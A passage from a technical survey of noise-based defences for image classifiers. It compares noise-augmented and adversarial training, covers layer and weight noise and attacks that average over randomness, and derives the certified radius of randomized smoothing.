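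Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, provide better evidence that some of the gain is real. They ran 20 steps of PGD directly against noise-trained networks that answered without voting and compared the results with those of smoothed classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a collection of German traffic signs. At low noise levels, the networks without voting were often about as accurate under attack as the smoothed classifiers. The comparison is imperfect because the smoothed classifiers faced a different attack, which Salman and colleagues had adapted to voting. Twenty steps of PGD may also miss errors that a longer search would find.

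### Stronger attacks and recent measurements

Researchers now often rely on AutoAttack, a combination of several complementary attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as the evaluation that the field widely considers most reliable. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), which studies low-compute, single-step forms of adversarial training, shows how much the choice of attack matters. One of its CIFAR-10 networks kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, but only 42.43% under AutoAttack. The PGD results for noise-trained networks are probably too favourable as well.

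The same paper casts doubt on FGSM training, the baseline that Zantedeschi and colleagues used. Plain FGSM training at 8/255 produced a network with 84.89% accuracy on clean images but 0.00% under AutoAttack. Such a network has learned to withstand little besides the single-step attack. The 2017 finding that noise beat FGSM training is therefore not evidence that noise could match adversarial training with a multi-step attack such as PGD.

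No later work seems to have tested the 2017 networks under stronger attacks, so it is unclear how much of their gain would survive. In the closest case, the *PRBench* network trained on the most damaging of several random perturbations did fairly well against PGD but lost all its accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner attack.

Direct comparisons between noise-augmented and adversarial training under current attacks are also hard to find. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) compares noise at the input with noise injected inside the network. Combining internal noise with input-noise training at σ = 0.25 worked better than either alone, particularly against strong attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, reports that AutoAttack pushes nearly all models without adversarial robustness below 10% accuracy. This result covers many kinds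 of training, so it is only weak evidence about noise in particular.

The flat-boundary formula suggests why noise training alone would do poorly in such a test. An attacker who can change each number in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255 can cross a flat boundary of random orientation at an ℓ2 distance of up to about 1.39. To keep the boundary that far away, a network would need an error rate of roughly one in 70 million under noise of σ = 0.25. Ford and colleagues' network, trained at this noise level, mislabelled 37.8% of its noisy test images. Keeping the boundary 0.25 away requires an error rate of only 16% at the same σ, which many images can meet. Noise training should therefore help most against short ℓ2 perturbations and least in the ℓ∞ tests that researchers usually use to judge adversarial training.

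### Whether noise can replace adversarial training

Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work, including Zantedeschi and colleagues', suggesting that noise could supplement or replace adversarial training. One argument for replacing it is that noise requires less computation. A ten-step attack adds ten gradient computations to every training update, whereas drawing Gaussian noise adds almost no computation. Zantedeschi and colleagues also argue that adversarial training protects the network in only a few directions around each image, usually one, while noise covers many directions and does not depend on any particular attack.

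The √d gap is a problem for this argument. Noise covers many directions, but almost all of them are nearly perpendicular to the direction of the nearest boundary. Once the network labels nearly all noisy copies correctly, further draws reveal little about errors close to the input, whereas PGD searches for those errors directly. In the network that Ford and colleagues tested, the nearest errors were farther away than they would be with a flat boundary, so multi-step adversarial training did not simply leave other directions unprotected.

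Noise training can do much better when data are plentiful. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial visual task with a known true decision boundary and approximated training on unlimited data. After ordinary training, adversarial examples existed almost everywhere. Restricting attacks to the surface where the data lie removed about 90% of the adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect against unrestricted attacks. Most of the remaining errors lay near the true boundary, where people also find the images difficult.

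Natural photographs are a harder case, partly because there are a limited number to train on. The CIFAR-10 network that reached 77.5% on noisy test images at σ = 0.15 had labelled 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, so much of what it learned about the neighbourhoods of training images did not carry over to new ones. Adding more noise samples around the same photographs might not close this gap.

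Noise has a stronger record as a supplement to adversarial training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports results for N-FGSM, which adds random noise to each image before the single attack step. At a perturbation size of 8/255, N-FGSM kept 41.65% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.00% for plain FGSM training. Its clean accuracy was 74.73%, lower than plain FGSM's. The noise keeps this low-compute form of adversarial training from collapsing, but the attack step still finds the nearby errors.

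### Noise as a target in itself

There is a case for noise training even if it does not replace adversarial training. Ford and colleagues argue that a classifier that fails on ordinary noisy images is already insecure, whatever its robust radius around clean ones. They support this with the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that if a share μ of the noisy copies of an image is mislabeled, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. This holds for a decision boundary of any shape, but it bounds distances from the noisy copies, not from the clean image. Making the classifier robust around noisy images too therefore requires reducing its error rate in noise.

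Another advantage is that the error rate in noise is much easier to measure than a robust radius, as Ford and colleagues point out. The published conference version of their paper proposes it as a test for defences. A thousand random draws are enough to estimate an error rate of 1% to within about 0.6 percentage points, and the estimate doesn't depend on a search for adversarial examples, which could fail. Ford and colleagues applied the test to several ImageNet defences, such as JPEG compression and random resizing, that had appeared to work only because they disrupted the gradients that attacks rely on. None of these defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

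The test can also reject a network that does resist attacks. An adversarially trained MNIST network withstood small ℓ∞ perturbations, apparently by rounding pixel values towards black or white. In Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, it labelled only 78.2% of the digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. A poor result in noise is therefore a reason to examine a claimed defence more closely, but it doesn't prove that the defence has failed.

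Robustness to Gaussian noise also carries over unevenly to other kinds of image corruption. On a benchmark of common corruptions for CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 76.3% for an ordinary network, 80.9% after adversarial training and 81.2% after training with noise levels up to 0.1. With noise levels up to 0.4, the average fell to 74.7%. Under the most severe reduction in contrast, accuracy was 85.7% for the ordinary network, 55.3% for the adversarially trained one and 19.4% for the one trained with the milder noise. The benefit could be fragile even on Gaussian noise. An ImageNet network trained on noise labelled 57% of the images correctly at the benchmark's highest noise setting, but only 10% when the noisy images came from compressed JPEG files, although a person can hardly see the difference.

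## Noise in the activations and weights

Some methods add noise inside the network, to its activations or weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, the weights, and passes its outputs, the activations, to the next layer. Unlike noise added to the image, this noise does not correspond to a fixed distance in the input space, because its effect depends on how much the earlier layers stretch the differences between images. Most of these methods also keep adding noise when the network is in use, so the same image can get different labels on different queries. Each draw of the noise produces a slightly different network with its own decision regions, so no single robust radius describes them all.

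A network has to train with such noise to work with it. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that noise of just σ = 0.02, added only at test time, reduced one network to random guessing.

### Random Self-Ensemble

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, put a noise layer in front of every convolution, the main type of layer in image networks. The noise layer replaces its input h with

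h + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

and draws new noise on every pass. For a CIFAR-10 network of the VGG-16 design, they used σ = 0.2 in front of the first convolution and 0.1 in front of the others. Training minimises the average over the training examples of E[L(f_ε(x), y)], where f_ε is the network with one set of draws. At test time, the program runs the image through the network n times, adds up the probabilities for each label and returns the label with the largest total. Accuracy on unperturbed images stopped improving at about ten passes, but the main experiments used 50.

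This procedure resembles the vote of a smoothed classifier, but it averages probabilities instead of counting labels and gives no certified radius. Noise in training and noise at test time both contributed to the result. With noise only at test time, accuracy fell to about 20% even without an attack. With noise only in training, the network did worse under weak attacks than with both.

The main test was the Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for a short perturbation that causes an error. A constant c sets how heavily the attack weights causing the error relative to keeping the perturbation short. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its input-noise row shows results for the method of Zantedeschi and colleagues.

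| Defence | c = 0.01 | c = 0.06 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.38% | 5.06% | 2.19% |
| FGSM adversarial training | 27.00% | 4.13% | 1.44% |
| Input noise in training | 75.06% | 30.94% | 13.50% |
| Random Self-Ensemble | 90.00% | 79.44% | 34.75% |

The same c can produce perturbations of different lengths on different networks, so the columns do not correspond to fixed radii. Liu and colleagues also compare the methods by perturbation length. At an average ℓ2 length of 0.21, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of images against the undefended network and on about 20% against their own. Adversarial training with PGD did slightly better but took about ten times as long.

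They let the attack account for the randomness, but they also say the test-time noise is partly meant to disturb the gradients that attacks use. The advantage depended on the attack. *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) lists Random Self-Ensemble at 40% accuracy under PGD, compared with 46.1% for adversarial training on a different network.

### A penalty on the derivatives of every layer

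Bishop's expansion for input noise extends to the hidden layers. In *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, h₀ is the image, h_k the activations of layer k, and h_L the final scores. J_k is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to h_k, and H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. If noise of level σ_k enters at each layer before the last, averaging over it adds to the loss

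R = ½ Σₖ σₖ² Tr(JₖᵀHJₖ)

and a remainder with higher derivatives. For the squared error, H is the identity matrix, so each term is σₖ²/2 times the sum of the squared entries of J_k. The term for k = 0 is the familiar penalty from input noise.

By the chain rule, J_k is a product of the derivatives of all the layers after k. The last layer's derivatives therefore appear in every term of R and the first layer's only in the term for k = 0, so noise throughout the network restrains the layers near the output most. In tests on six-layer networks, R was larger than the remainder at 250 random starting points and throughout the first 100 training steps. Training with R instead of the noise gave similar loss curves. These networks were small, so the approximation may be worse in the deep networks that researchers attack.

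Liu and colleagues interpreted their noise as a penalty on the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the loss can change. But their expansion contains the trace of a matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature, and a function that rises in a straight line has no curvature, however steep it is. R is a better account because it contains the slopes.

The slope that matters for the decision boundary is J₀, which relates the scores to the image. Adding noise only to a hidden layer may not reduce this slope. For example, a network with one hidden unit h = ax and output bh has slope ab. Under the squared error, noise in h adds a penalty of σ²b²/2, which is 8σ² when a = 1 and b = 4, but 0.08σ² when a = 10 and b = 0.4. Both networks compute 4x, so they have the same boundary even though the second has a penalty 100 times smaller. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by enlarging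 the activations before the noise is added. This does not work for noise in the image, because its penalty depends on the product ab.

A network can also offset noise in the weights by changing scale. If a unit computes w·h, adding noise ε with standard deviation σ to each weight changes the result by ε·h, which has standard deviation σ‖h‖. Larger weights and smaller activations therefore reduce the noise relative to w·h.

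### Parametric Noise Injection

Rakin and colleagues tie the noise to the spread of the numbers it disturbs, which makes rescaling less useful. Each entry v of a layer's weights or activations becomes

v + αη, with η drawn from N(0, s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the entries in that layer. (The printed formula for s omits a square.) The factor α sets the strength of the noise. Each layer has one, and training adjusts it by gradient descent along with the weights. The loss gives equal weight to the clean image x and an adversarial version x̂:

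½L(x, y) + ½L(x̂, y)

PGD computes x̂ during training, with the noise switched on.

Training on adversarial examples is essential. Without it, α fell below 0.01 in every layer and accuracy under PGD was 0.00%. This may be because the derivative penalty is positive and grows with the square of the noise level, so gradient descent can lower the loss by removing the noise. When training includes adversarial examples, noise can help lower the loss, perhaps because a perturbation computed for one draw of the noise does less damage under the next. If so, the noise may be making the attack less accurate without moving the network's decision boundary.

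Rakin and colleagues tested each trained network with the noise on and with it off. The results below are for ResNet-20, a small CIFAR-10 network, attacked with seven steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. All the networks had adversarial training.

| Location of the noise | Clean accuracy, noise on | Under PGD, noise on | Under PGD, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84% | 39.14% | 39.14% |
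| Weights | 84.89% | 45.94% | 31.45% |
| Layer outputs | 85.22% | 43.83% | 33.93% |
| Image | 85.10% | 43.25% | 34.87% |

Adversarial training with noise in the weights does 6.8 percentage points better than adversarial training alone when the noise is left on at test time, but the same weights do 7.7 points worse when it is turned off. In larger networks, six of the seven architectures tested also fell below their adversarially trained counterparts with the noise off. Any protection the method gives therefore comes mostly from the randomness at test time.

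The researchers considered whether the noise merely hid the gradient. They checked the network for five known signs of this, such as single-step attacks working better than repeated ones, and found none. The network also remained more robust than one trained with plain adversarial training when they increased PGD to 100 steps, whereas they expected a defence that relied on bad gradients to fail eventually. However, each of those steps used the gradient from a single draw of the noise.

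### What theory guarantees for a random network

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, prove that some protection from test-time noise is real. They treat the network's answer to an image x as a probability distribution M(x) over labels. Suppose that Gaussian noise of level σ enters after layer i, and that a perturbation of length at most α can move the activations there by at most Δ. The Rényi divergence of order λ, a measure of the difference between two distributions, is then at most

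ε = λΔ²/(2σ²)

between M(x) and M(x + τ), for every perturbation τ within that length. The later layers do not appear in the formula because further processing cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Enlarging the activations in front of the noise increases Δ and weakens the guarantee, the same loophole as before.

Their second theorem turns this into a limit on the accuracy an attacker can remove:

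loss of accuracy ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) E[e^(−H(M(x)))]

H is the entropy of the label distribution, which is zero if the network always gives the same label. The limit covers every attack, including attacks that average over the noise, but it is loose. If the network gives one label 90% of the time and another 10%, H is 0.325 and the limit is 28 percentage points even for a perturbation of length zero, which cannot lower accuracy. The limit rises to 90 points for a perturbation of length 0.5, with noise of σ = 0.25 in the image and λ = 1. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) extends the results to a wider class of random classifiers. Proofs for the vote over noisy copies also hold for any attack, and they give a radius for each image.

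Pinot and colleagues also attacked their networks, averaging over 80 draws of the noise at every step. A CIFAR-10 network with noise added to the image, equivalent to σ = 0.25, kept 58.7% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 45.6% for adversarial training. With noise in the first layer's activations, accuracy was 52.6%.

Two of their own results suggest that this PGD test was too weak. Their network without any noise kept 38.4% accuracy under it, while the undefended ResNet-20 of Rakin and colleagues fell to 0.00% after seven steps at almost the same distance. The attack also had not converged, since accuracy with noise in the first layer fell from 68.3% after 10 steps to 52.6% after 20. The researchers acknowledge that many more draws would weaken their results. The comparison with adversarial training is therefore unreliable, but the theorem does not depend on it.

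### Averaging over the noise

PGD uses the sign of the gradient to determine whether increasing a pixel raises or lowers the loss. Suppose the gradient for one pixel has a mean of 1 over the noise and a standard deviation of 5. A single draw gives the right sign only 58% of the time. The mean of 25 draws has a standard deviation of 1 and gives the right sign 84% of the time, and the mean of 100 draws does so 98% of the time. An attack that relies on single draws can therefore fail even when an adversarial example is close by. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several draws at each step of the attack.

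Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, applied it to Parametric Noise Injection. They used adversarial training to train new networks on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 on 100 of the classes and the transformer DeiT-S on all 1,000. The table shows the networks' accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack when the weights had one noise factor per layer.

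| Network and ℓ∞ distance | Without noise | With noise, single draws | With noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

Under the stronger test, a gain of almost ten points for the ResNet-50 at 4/255 became a loss of more than six. All 16 tested combinations of network, noise placement and distance showed the same reversal. Clean accuracy rose in all 16, so the noise seems to have traded some robustness for accuracy, whereas the weaker test had shown an improvement in both. These were not the original CIFAR-10 networks, but the original experiment with the noise switched off supports the same conclusion.

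The reported advantage of layer and weight noise over adversarial training has generally disappeared when researchers have tested it directly with attacks that average over the noise. The advantage over an undefended network is more credible. With noise in the first layer's activations, Pinot and colleagues measured 48.4% accuracy under a Carlini and Wagner attack averaged over 80 draws, compared with 3.4% without noise. A stronger attack would probably lower the 48.4% figure.

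The number of draws needed depends on the defence. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, averages 20 gradients per step for random networks. *DRIFT* (2025), which studies random filters rather than layer noise, found that going from 5 draws to 20 lowered measured accuracy by about 19 points at 8/255. About six of those points came between 10 draws and 20, so 20 may still have been too few. Even AutoAttack can overstate the robustness of a random defence. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that random-transformation models looked more robust under AutoAttack with ten draws per step than under a simpler averaged attack.

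*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends checking an attack by fixing one draw of the noise and attacking the resulting ordinary network. If the attack fails there too, it is probably faulty.

Averaging leaves the attacker with some uncertainty, because the network draws new noise after the attacker has chosen the perturbation. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) makes this point about defences that clean images with a random generative model. This uncertainty offers protection against a single query, but less if the attacker can try again. A perturbation that succeeds on 30% of draws has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent queries. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) questions whether randomness helps at all or only complicates evaluation.

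### Recent layer-noise designs

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) starts from a network whose layers cannot increase the distance between two inputs, and multiplies the activations after each block by random numbers between 0 and 1. One stated reason for the randomness is that a deterministic network exposes a gradient that attackers can exploit. Higher accuracy under PGD with single draws of the noise would not be enough evidence for this design, because noisier gradients alone could raise it. A separate claim, that the random network can at most double the distance between two inputs, requires that the random numbers not depend too strongly on the activations they multiply.

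*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tests an existing defence, RFD, which adds noise to hidden features when the network is queried. The test ran the Square attack, which needs only the network's outputs, on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and averaged up to ten outputs per step. The attack succeeded against RFD about 70% of the time, which is adequate evidence of a weakness. The paper's own defence, which randomises the final scores, held up better, but the same test gives only an upper bound on its robustness. Similarly, the gains that *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* reports for internal noise are evidence of a larger correct-classification region only if they persist when the attack averages over that noise.

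## Voting over noisy copies and the certified radius

When a smoothed classifier labels an image by a vote over noisy copies of it, there is a proof that an attacker must move the image at least a certain distance to change the result. Averaging a noisy network's answers does not by itself give such a guarantee. The vote at x depends on the share of noisy copies around x that falls in each decision region of the base classifier f. If the image moves a little, the new distribution of noisy copies still overlaps much of the old one. The vote shares therefore change gradually, however jagged f's boundary is, and a label with a large lead cannot lose it over a short distance.

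### The theorem

Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that get the most frequent label, A, and p_B the share that get the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier returns A at every point within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With only two labels, p_B equals 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). At σ = 0.25, a share of 0.99 gives a radius of 0.58, a share of 0.9 gives 0.32 and a share of 0.6 only 0.06.

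Ford and colleagues use the same two-label formula to estimate a single network's distance to its nearest error, but for the vote it gives a guarantee, whatever the shape of the boundary. The base classifier can be any function, even a random one, because the proof uses only the vote shares. Methods that certify the network itself have to analyse its layers. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods of this kind did not scale beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, and that smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet images.

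Lecuyer and colleagues had introduced the method and derived a smaller radius from differential privacy, a theory of how little a random output reveals about its input. For p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, their formula gives about 0.14. Li and colleagues then used the Rényi divergence to prove a larger radius, though still smaller than R.

### The proof for two classes

Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and f assigns A to a fraction p_A > 1/2 of the noisy copies of x. An attacker adds a perturbation δ to x, and we need to show that A still gets more than half of the votes at x + δ.

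The share at x does not determine the share at x + δ, because many different base classifiers would produce the same p_A. The proof looks for the worst of them, the one that gives A the smallest share at x + δ. To construct it, we may assign label B to any region that holds a share 1 − p_A of the cloud around x. The region should hold as much as possible of the cloud around x + δ, so it should consist of the points where the second cloud is densest relative to the first. At a point z, the ratio of the two densities is

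exp( δᵀ(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

This ratio depends on z only through δᵀ(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst region for label B is therefore a half-space containing every point beyond a certain distance in that direction, with its boundary perpendicular to δ. This is the same reasoning as in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result about the best test for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from.

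The rest is a short calculation. In the direction of δ, the noise has standard deviation σ. For label A to receive a share p_A at x, the plane must be σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. Moving the image by δ brings it closer to the plane by ‖δ‖, so the share of A at x + δ is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where Φ converts standard deviations back into shares. This exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). No base classifier with the same p_A does worse, so the real network also keeps a majority for A within that distance. With p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, for example, A keeps at least 91% of the votes after a perturbation of length 0.25 and at least 63% after one of length 0.5. At 0.58 the guaranteed share reaches 50%.

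The calculation also shows that Φ⁻¹ of any label's share changes by at most 1 when the image moves by a distance of σ. Levine and colleagues and Salman and colleagues later proved a more general version. The certified radius is a case of the rule that the robust radius is at least the margin divided by the largest gradient. The largest gradient on the way to the boundary is unknown for the base classifier but is at most 1/σ for the vote.

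With more than two labels, the value for A falls by at most ‖δ‖/σ and the value for the runner-up rises by at most as much. A stays ahead as long as

Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ

which rearranges to ‖δ‖ < R. The runner-up's share can matter a good deal. If A has 60% of the votes and no other label has more than 10%, the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.19, three times the 0.06 that would hold if a single rival had the remaining 40%.

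### In what sense the bound is tight

R is the largest radius the vote shares alone can certify. For any perturbation δ longer than R, Cohen and colleagues point to the classifier from the proof, which has the same shares at x but a different winner at x + δ. Someone who knows only p_A and p_B cannot rule out that this is the base classifier. Because the argument works in every direction, the perturbations the shares can certify form exactly an ℓ2 ball.

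The smoothed classifier's label can stay the same well outside the ball, so the robust radius can be far larger than R. The two are equal if the base classifier is linear with two classes. In that case voting leaves every label as it was, and R is the true distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme example of the gap on a line with σ = 1, where f gives the wrong label between −t and t and the right label everywhere else. If t is 0.613, 46% of the noisy copies of the point 0 get the wrong label, and the share is smaller at any other point. The right label therefore wins the vote everywhere, and the robust radius at 0 is infinite. But the right label's share at 0 is only 54%, which certifies a radius of 0.1. Certifying a larger radius would require some information about where the wrong labels lie, which the vote shares do not provide.

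### Computing a certificate

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certification program estimates it from random draws. With the standard settings of Cohen and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. Pass 100 noisy copies of the image through the base classifier and take the most frequent label as the guess for A.
2. Pass 100,000 new noisy copies through the base classifier and count how many get label A.
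3. Compute from this count a lower bound p_low on the true share p_A, using a standard method (the Clopper–Pearson interval) that gives a correct bound with a probability of at least 99.9%.
4. If p_low is above one half, return label A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_low). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs new draws because reusing those from step 1 would exaggerate the share of a label that happened to do well in them. A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm. If A is not the true winner, its share is at most one half, so step 3 produces a bound above one half at most 0.1% of the time, and the procedure usually abstains.

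If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, p_low is about 0.989 and the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.57. The radius would be 0.58 if the true share were known to be 0.99. With only 1,000 copies, of which 990 agree, the radius drops to about 0.49.

The program assumes the runner-up's share could be as large as 1 − p_low instead of estimating it separately. Cohen and colleagues chose this because most of the votes that do not go to A tend to go to a single rival. Under this assumption, an image with 40% of the votes for A and 20% for the runner-up gets no certificate, although the theorem would allow a radius of 0.07 at σ = 0.25.

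The 0.1% failure rate applies to each image, so a test of 10,000 images could contain up to ten wrong certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction that turns the reported certified accuracy into a lower bound for the whole test set. At 99.9% confidence, it subtracts about one percentage point for the 500 ImageNet images they tested and about 0.2 points for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

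Certification took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on one graphics card of the time. Getting the label without a radius takes much less time. A separate procedure does this by testing whether the leading label is ahead of the runner-up by more than chance would explain, and it abstains if not. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it needed 0.15 seconds for 100 copies and abstained on 12% of the images, most of which the full vote would have got wrong. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

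An attacker can exploit the abstentions. A perturbation slightly shorter than R may bring the vote close to an even split. The certificate still holds, since A would win an exact count, but a few hundred copies are too few to establish the winner, so the procedure will often abstain.

### The ceiling on the radius

Even when every copy gets the same label, the draws cannot prove that p_A is 1. The lower bound is then the share at which n agreeing draws in a row would have a probability of only 0.1%. Solving pⁿ = 0.001 gives p_low = 0.001^(1/n), and the largest radius that the program can return is

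R_max = σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n))

For n = 100,000, p_low is 0.99993 and R_max is 3.81σ.

| Noisy copies per image | Largest certifiable radius | At σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

With 100,000 copies, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, even for a classifier that gives every input the same label and so has an infinite robust radius. Using a million copies raises this ceiling by only 14%, so increasing σ is a more practical way to certify larger radii. The ceiling is also why a plot of certified accuracy against radius falls gradually and then drops to zero at one point.

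More noise enlarges the certified radius only if the base classifier still gives enough of the noisy copies the same label. The image with p_A = 0.99 has a radius of 0.58 at σ = 0.25. If σ doubles to 0.5, keeping that radius requires a p_A of Φ(0.58/0.5), or about 0.88. At the higher noise level, a p_A of 0.95 would increase the radius to 0.82, but a p_A of 0.80 would reduce it to 0.42.

A flat boundary at distance 0.58 would also produce the break-even share of 0.88 at σ = 0.5. When the boundary is flat, the fall in the share cancels the rise in σ, so the radius is the same at every noise level. Doubling the noise therefore increases the radius only when the base classifier's share at the higher noise level is larger than a flat boundary would give. To achieve this, researchers usually have to train a new base classifier at that level.

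### Why useful radii need noise training

The theorem holds however the base classifier was trained, but it guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. A network that labelled every noisy CIFAR-10 image "frog" would have the largest certifiable radius on every test image and misclassify 90% of them. To get a large radius around the correct label, the network has to recognise most noisy copies of the image, and ordinary training doesn't include images this noisy. At σ = 0.5, a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is at an ℓ2 distance of 27.7 from the original.

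Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. They certified networks with and without noise-augmented training at σ = 0.5, using a 110-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer for ImageNet. The table shows certified accuracy with the standard sampling procedure.

| Data and training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
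|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, with noise | 63.4% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, with noise | 56.5% | 45.4% | 34.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinarily trained network's vote was less accurate than random guessing, which would get 10% right. Five other smoothing methods in the same comparison also certified no more than 13.0% of CIFAR-10 images without noise training. Noise training would presumably make less difference at lower noise levels, where the noisy copies stay closer to the photographs.

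Noise-augmented training suits the vote because lowering its cross-entropy loss raises a lower bound on the average probability s(x + η) that the network assigns to the true label of a noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues derive this from Jensen's inequality:

log E[s(x + η)] ≥ E[log s(x + η)]

where η is the noise and the right-hand side is the negative of the training loss.

The vote counts each copy as one or zero. A small change in the network's parameters usually changes no labels, so gradient descent cannot use this count and uses the probability s instead. This probability can understate or overstate the vote. A copy counts as a full vote for the true label if the network assigns 0.4 to that label and 0.3 to each of two others, but as no vote if it assigns 0.45 to the true label and 0.55 to one rival. The loss still bounds the vote without any approximation. The network can mislabel a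 copy only if it assigns at most 0.5 to the true label, and the loss on that copy is then at least ln 2, or 0.693. The share of mislabelled copies therefore cannot exceed the average loss divided by 0.693. An average loss of 0.05 on the noisy copies of an image guarantees that p_A is at least 0.93, and hence a radius of about 0.37 at σ = 0.25. Above an average loss of 0.35, the bound no longer guarantees a majority. The bound also applies only to images on which the loss has been measured, so a low training loss does not ensure large radii on new photographs.

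### Saving draws

The method's main practical drawback is the number of queries. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) reports hundreds or thousands of passes through the network per input. Voracek's method avoids some of these passes without weakening the guarantee. Its confidence bounds stay valid however long the sampling continues, so the program can stop as soon as it has enough evidence. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, this reduced the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds, while certified accuracy at radius 0 barely changed (from 63.4% to 63.6%). On ImageNet the time fell from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds. Two proposals from 2026 replace the noisy queries altogether, but their guarantees are weaker.

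### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Lin and colleagues propose to calculate the effect of the noise instead of sampling it. They treat the network as a feature extractor φ followed by a last layer with weights W. One pass through the network gives the features φ(x), and a further computation gives J, the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the image. For a noise vector η, they approximate the features as

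φ(x + η) ≈ φ(x) + Jη

Under this approximation, Gaussian noise in the image produces roughly Gaussian scores with mean Wφ(x) and a covariance of σ²WJJᵀWᵀ, to which they add terms for uncertainty about W. They then convert these scores into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. If label k has a mean score μ_k with variance v_k, and there are K labels, its Dirichlet parameter is

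α_k = (1/v_k) · (1 − 2/K + (e^{μ_k}/K²) Σⱼ e^{−μⱼ})

The program draws 100,000 lists of probabilities from this distribution and counts how often label A has the highest probability. As in the standard algorithm, it then computes a lower bound p_low on that share and a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p_low). These draws need no further passes through the network. Certification time fell to 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, certification with a compact network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

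The confidence bound in this procedure covers the random error in the Dirichlet draws but not the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the real network's votes. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues requires a bound that covers both. Lin and colleagues do prove a bound on the distance between the Dirichlet distribution and the one obtained from Gaussian scores, but it applies only when the variance of the scores is small, contains a constant of unspecified size, and is not used to compute the radius. It also assumes the scores are Gaussian, so it leaves out the error of the linear approximation.

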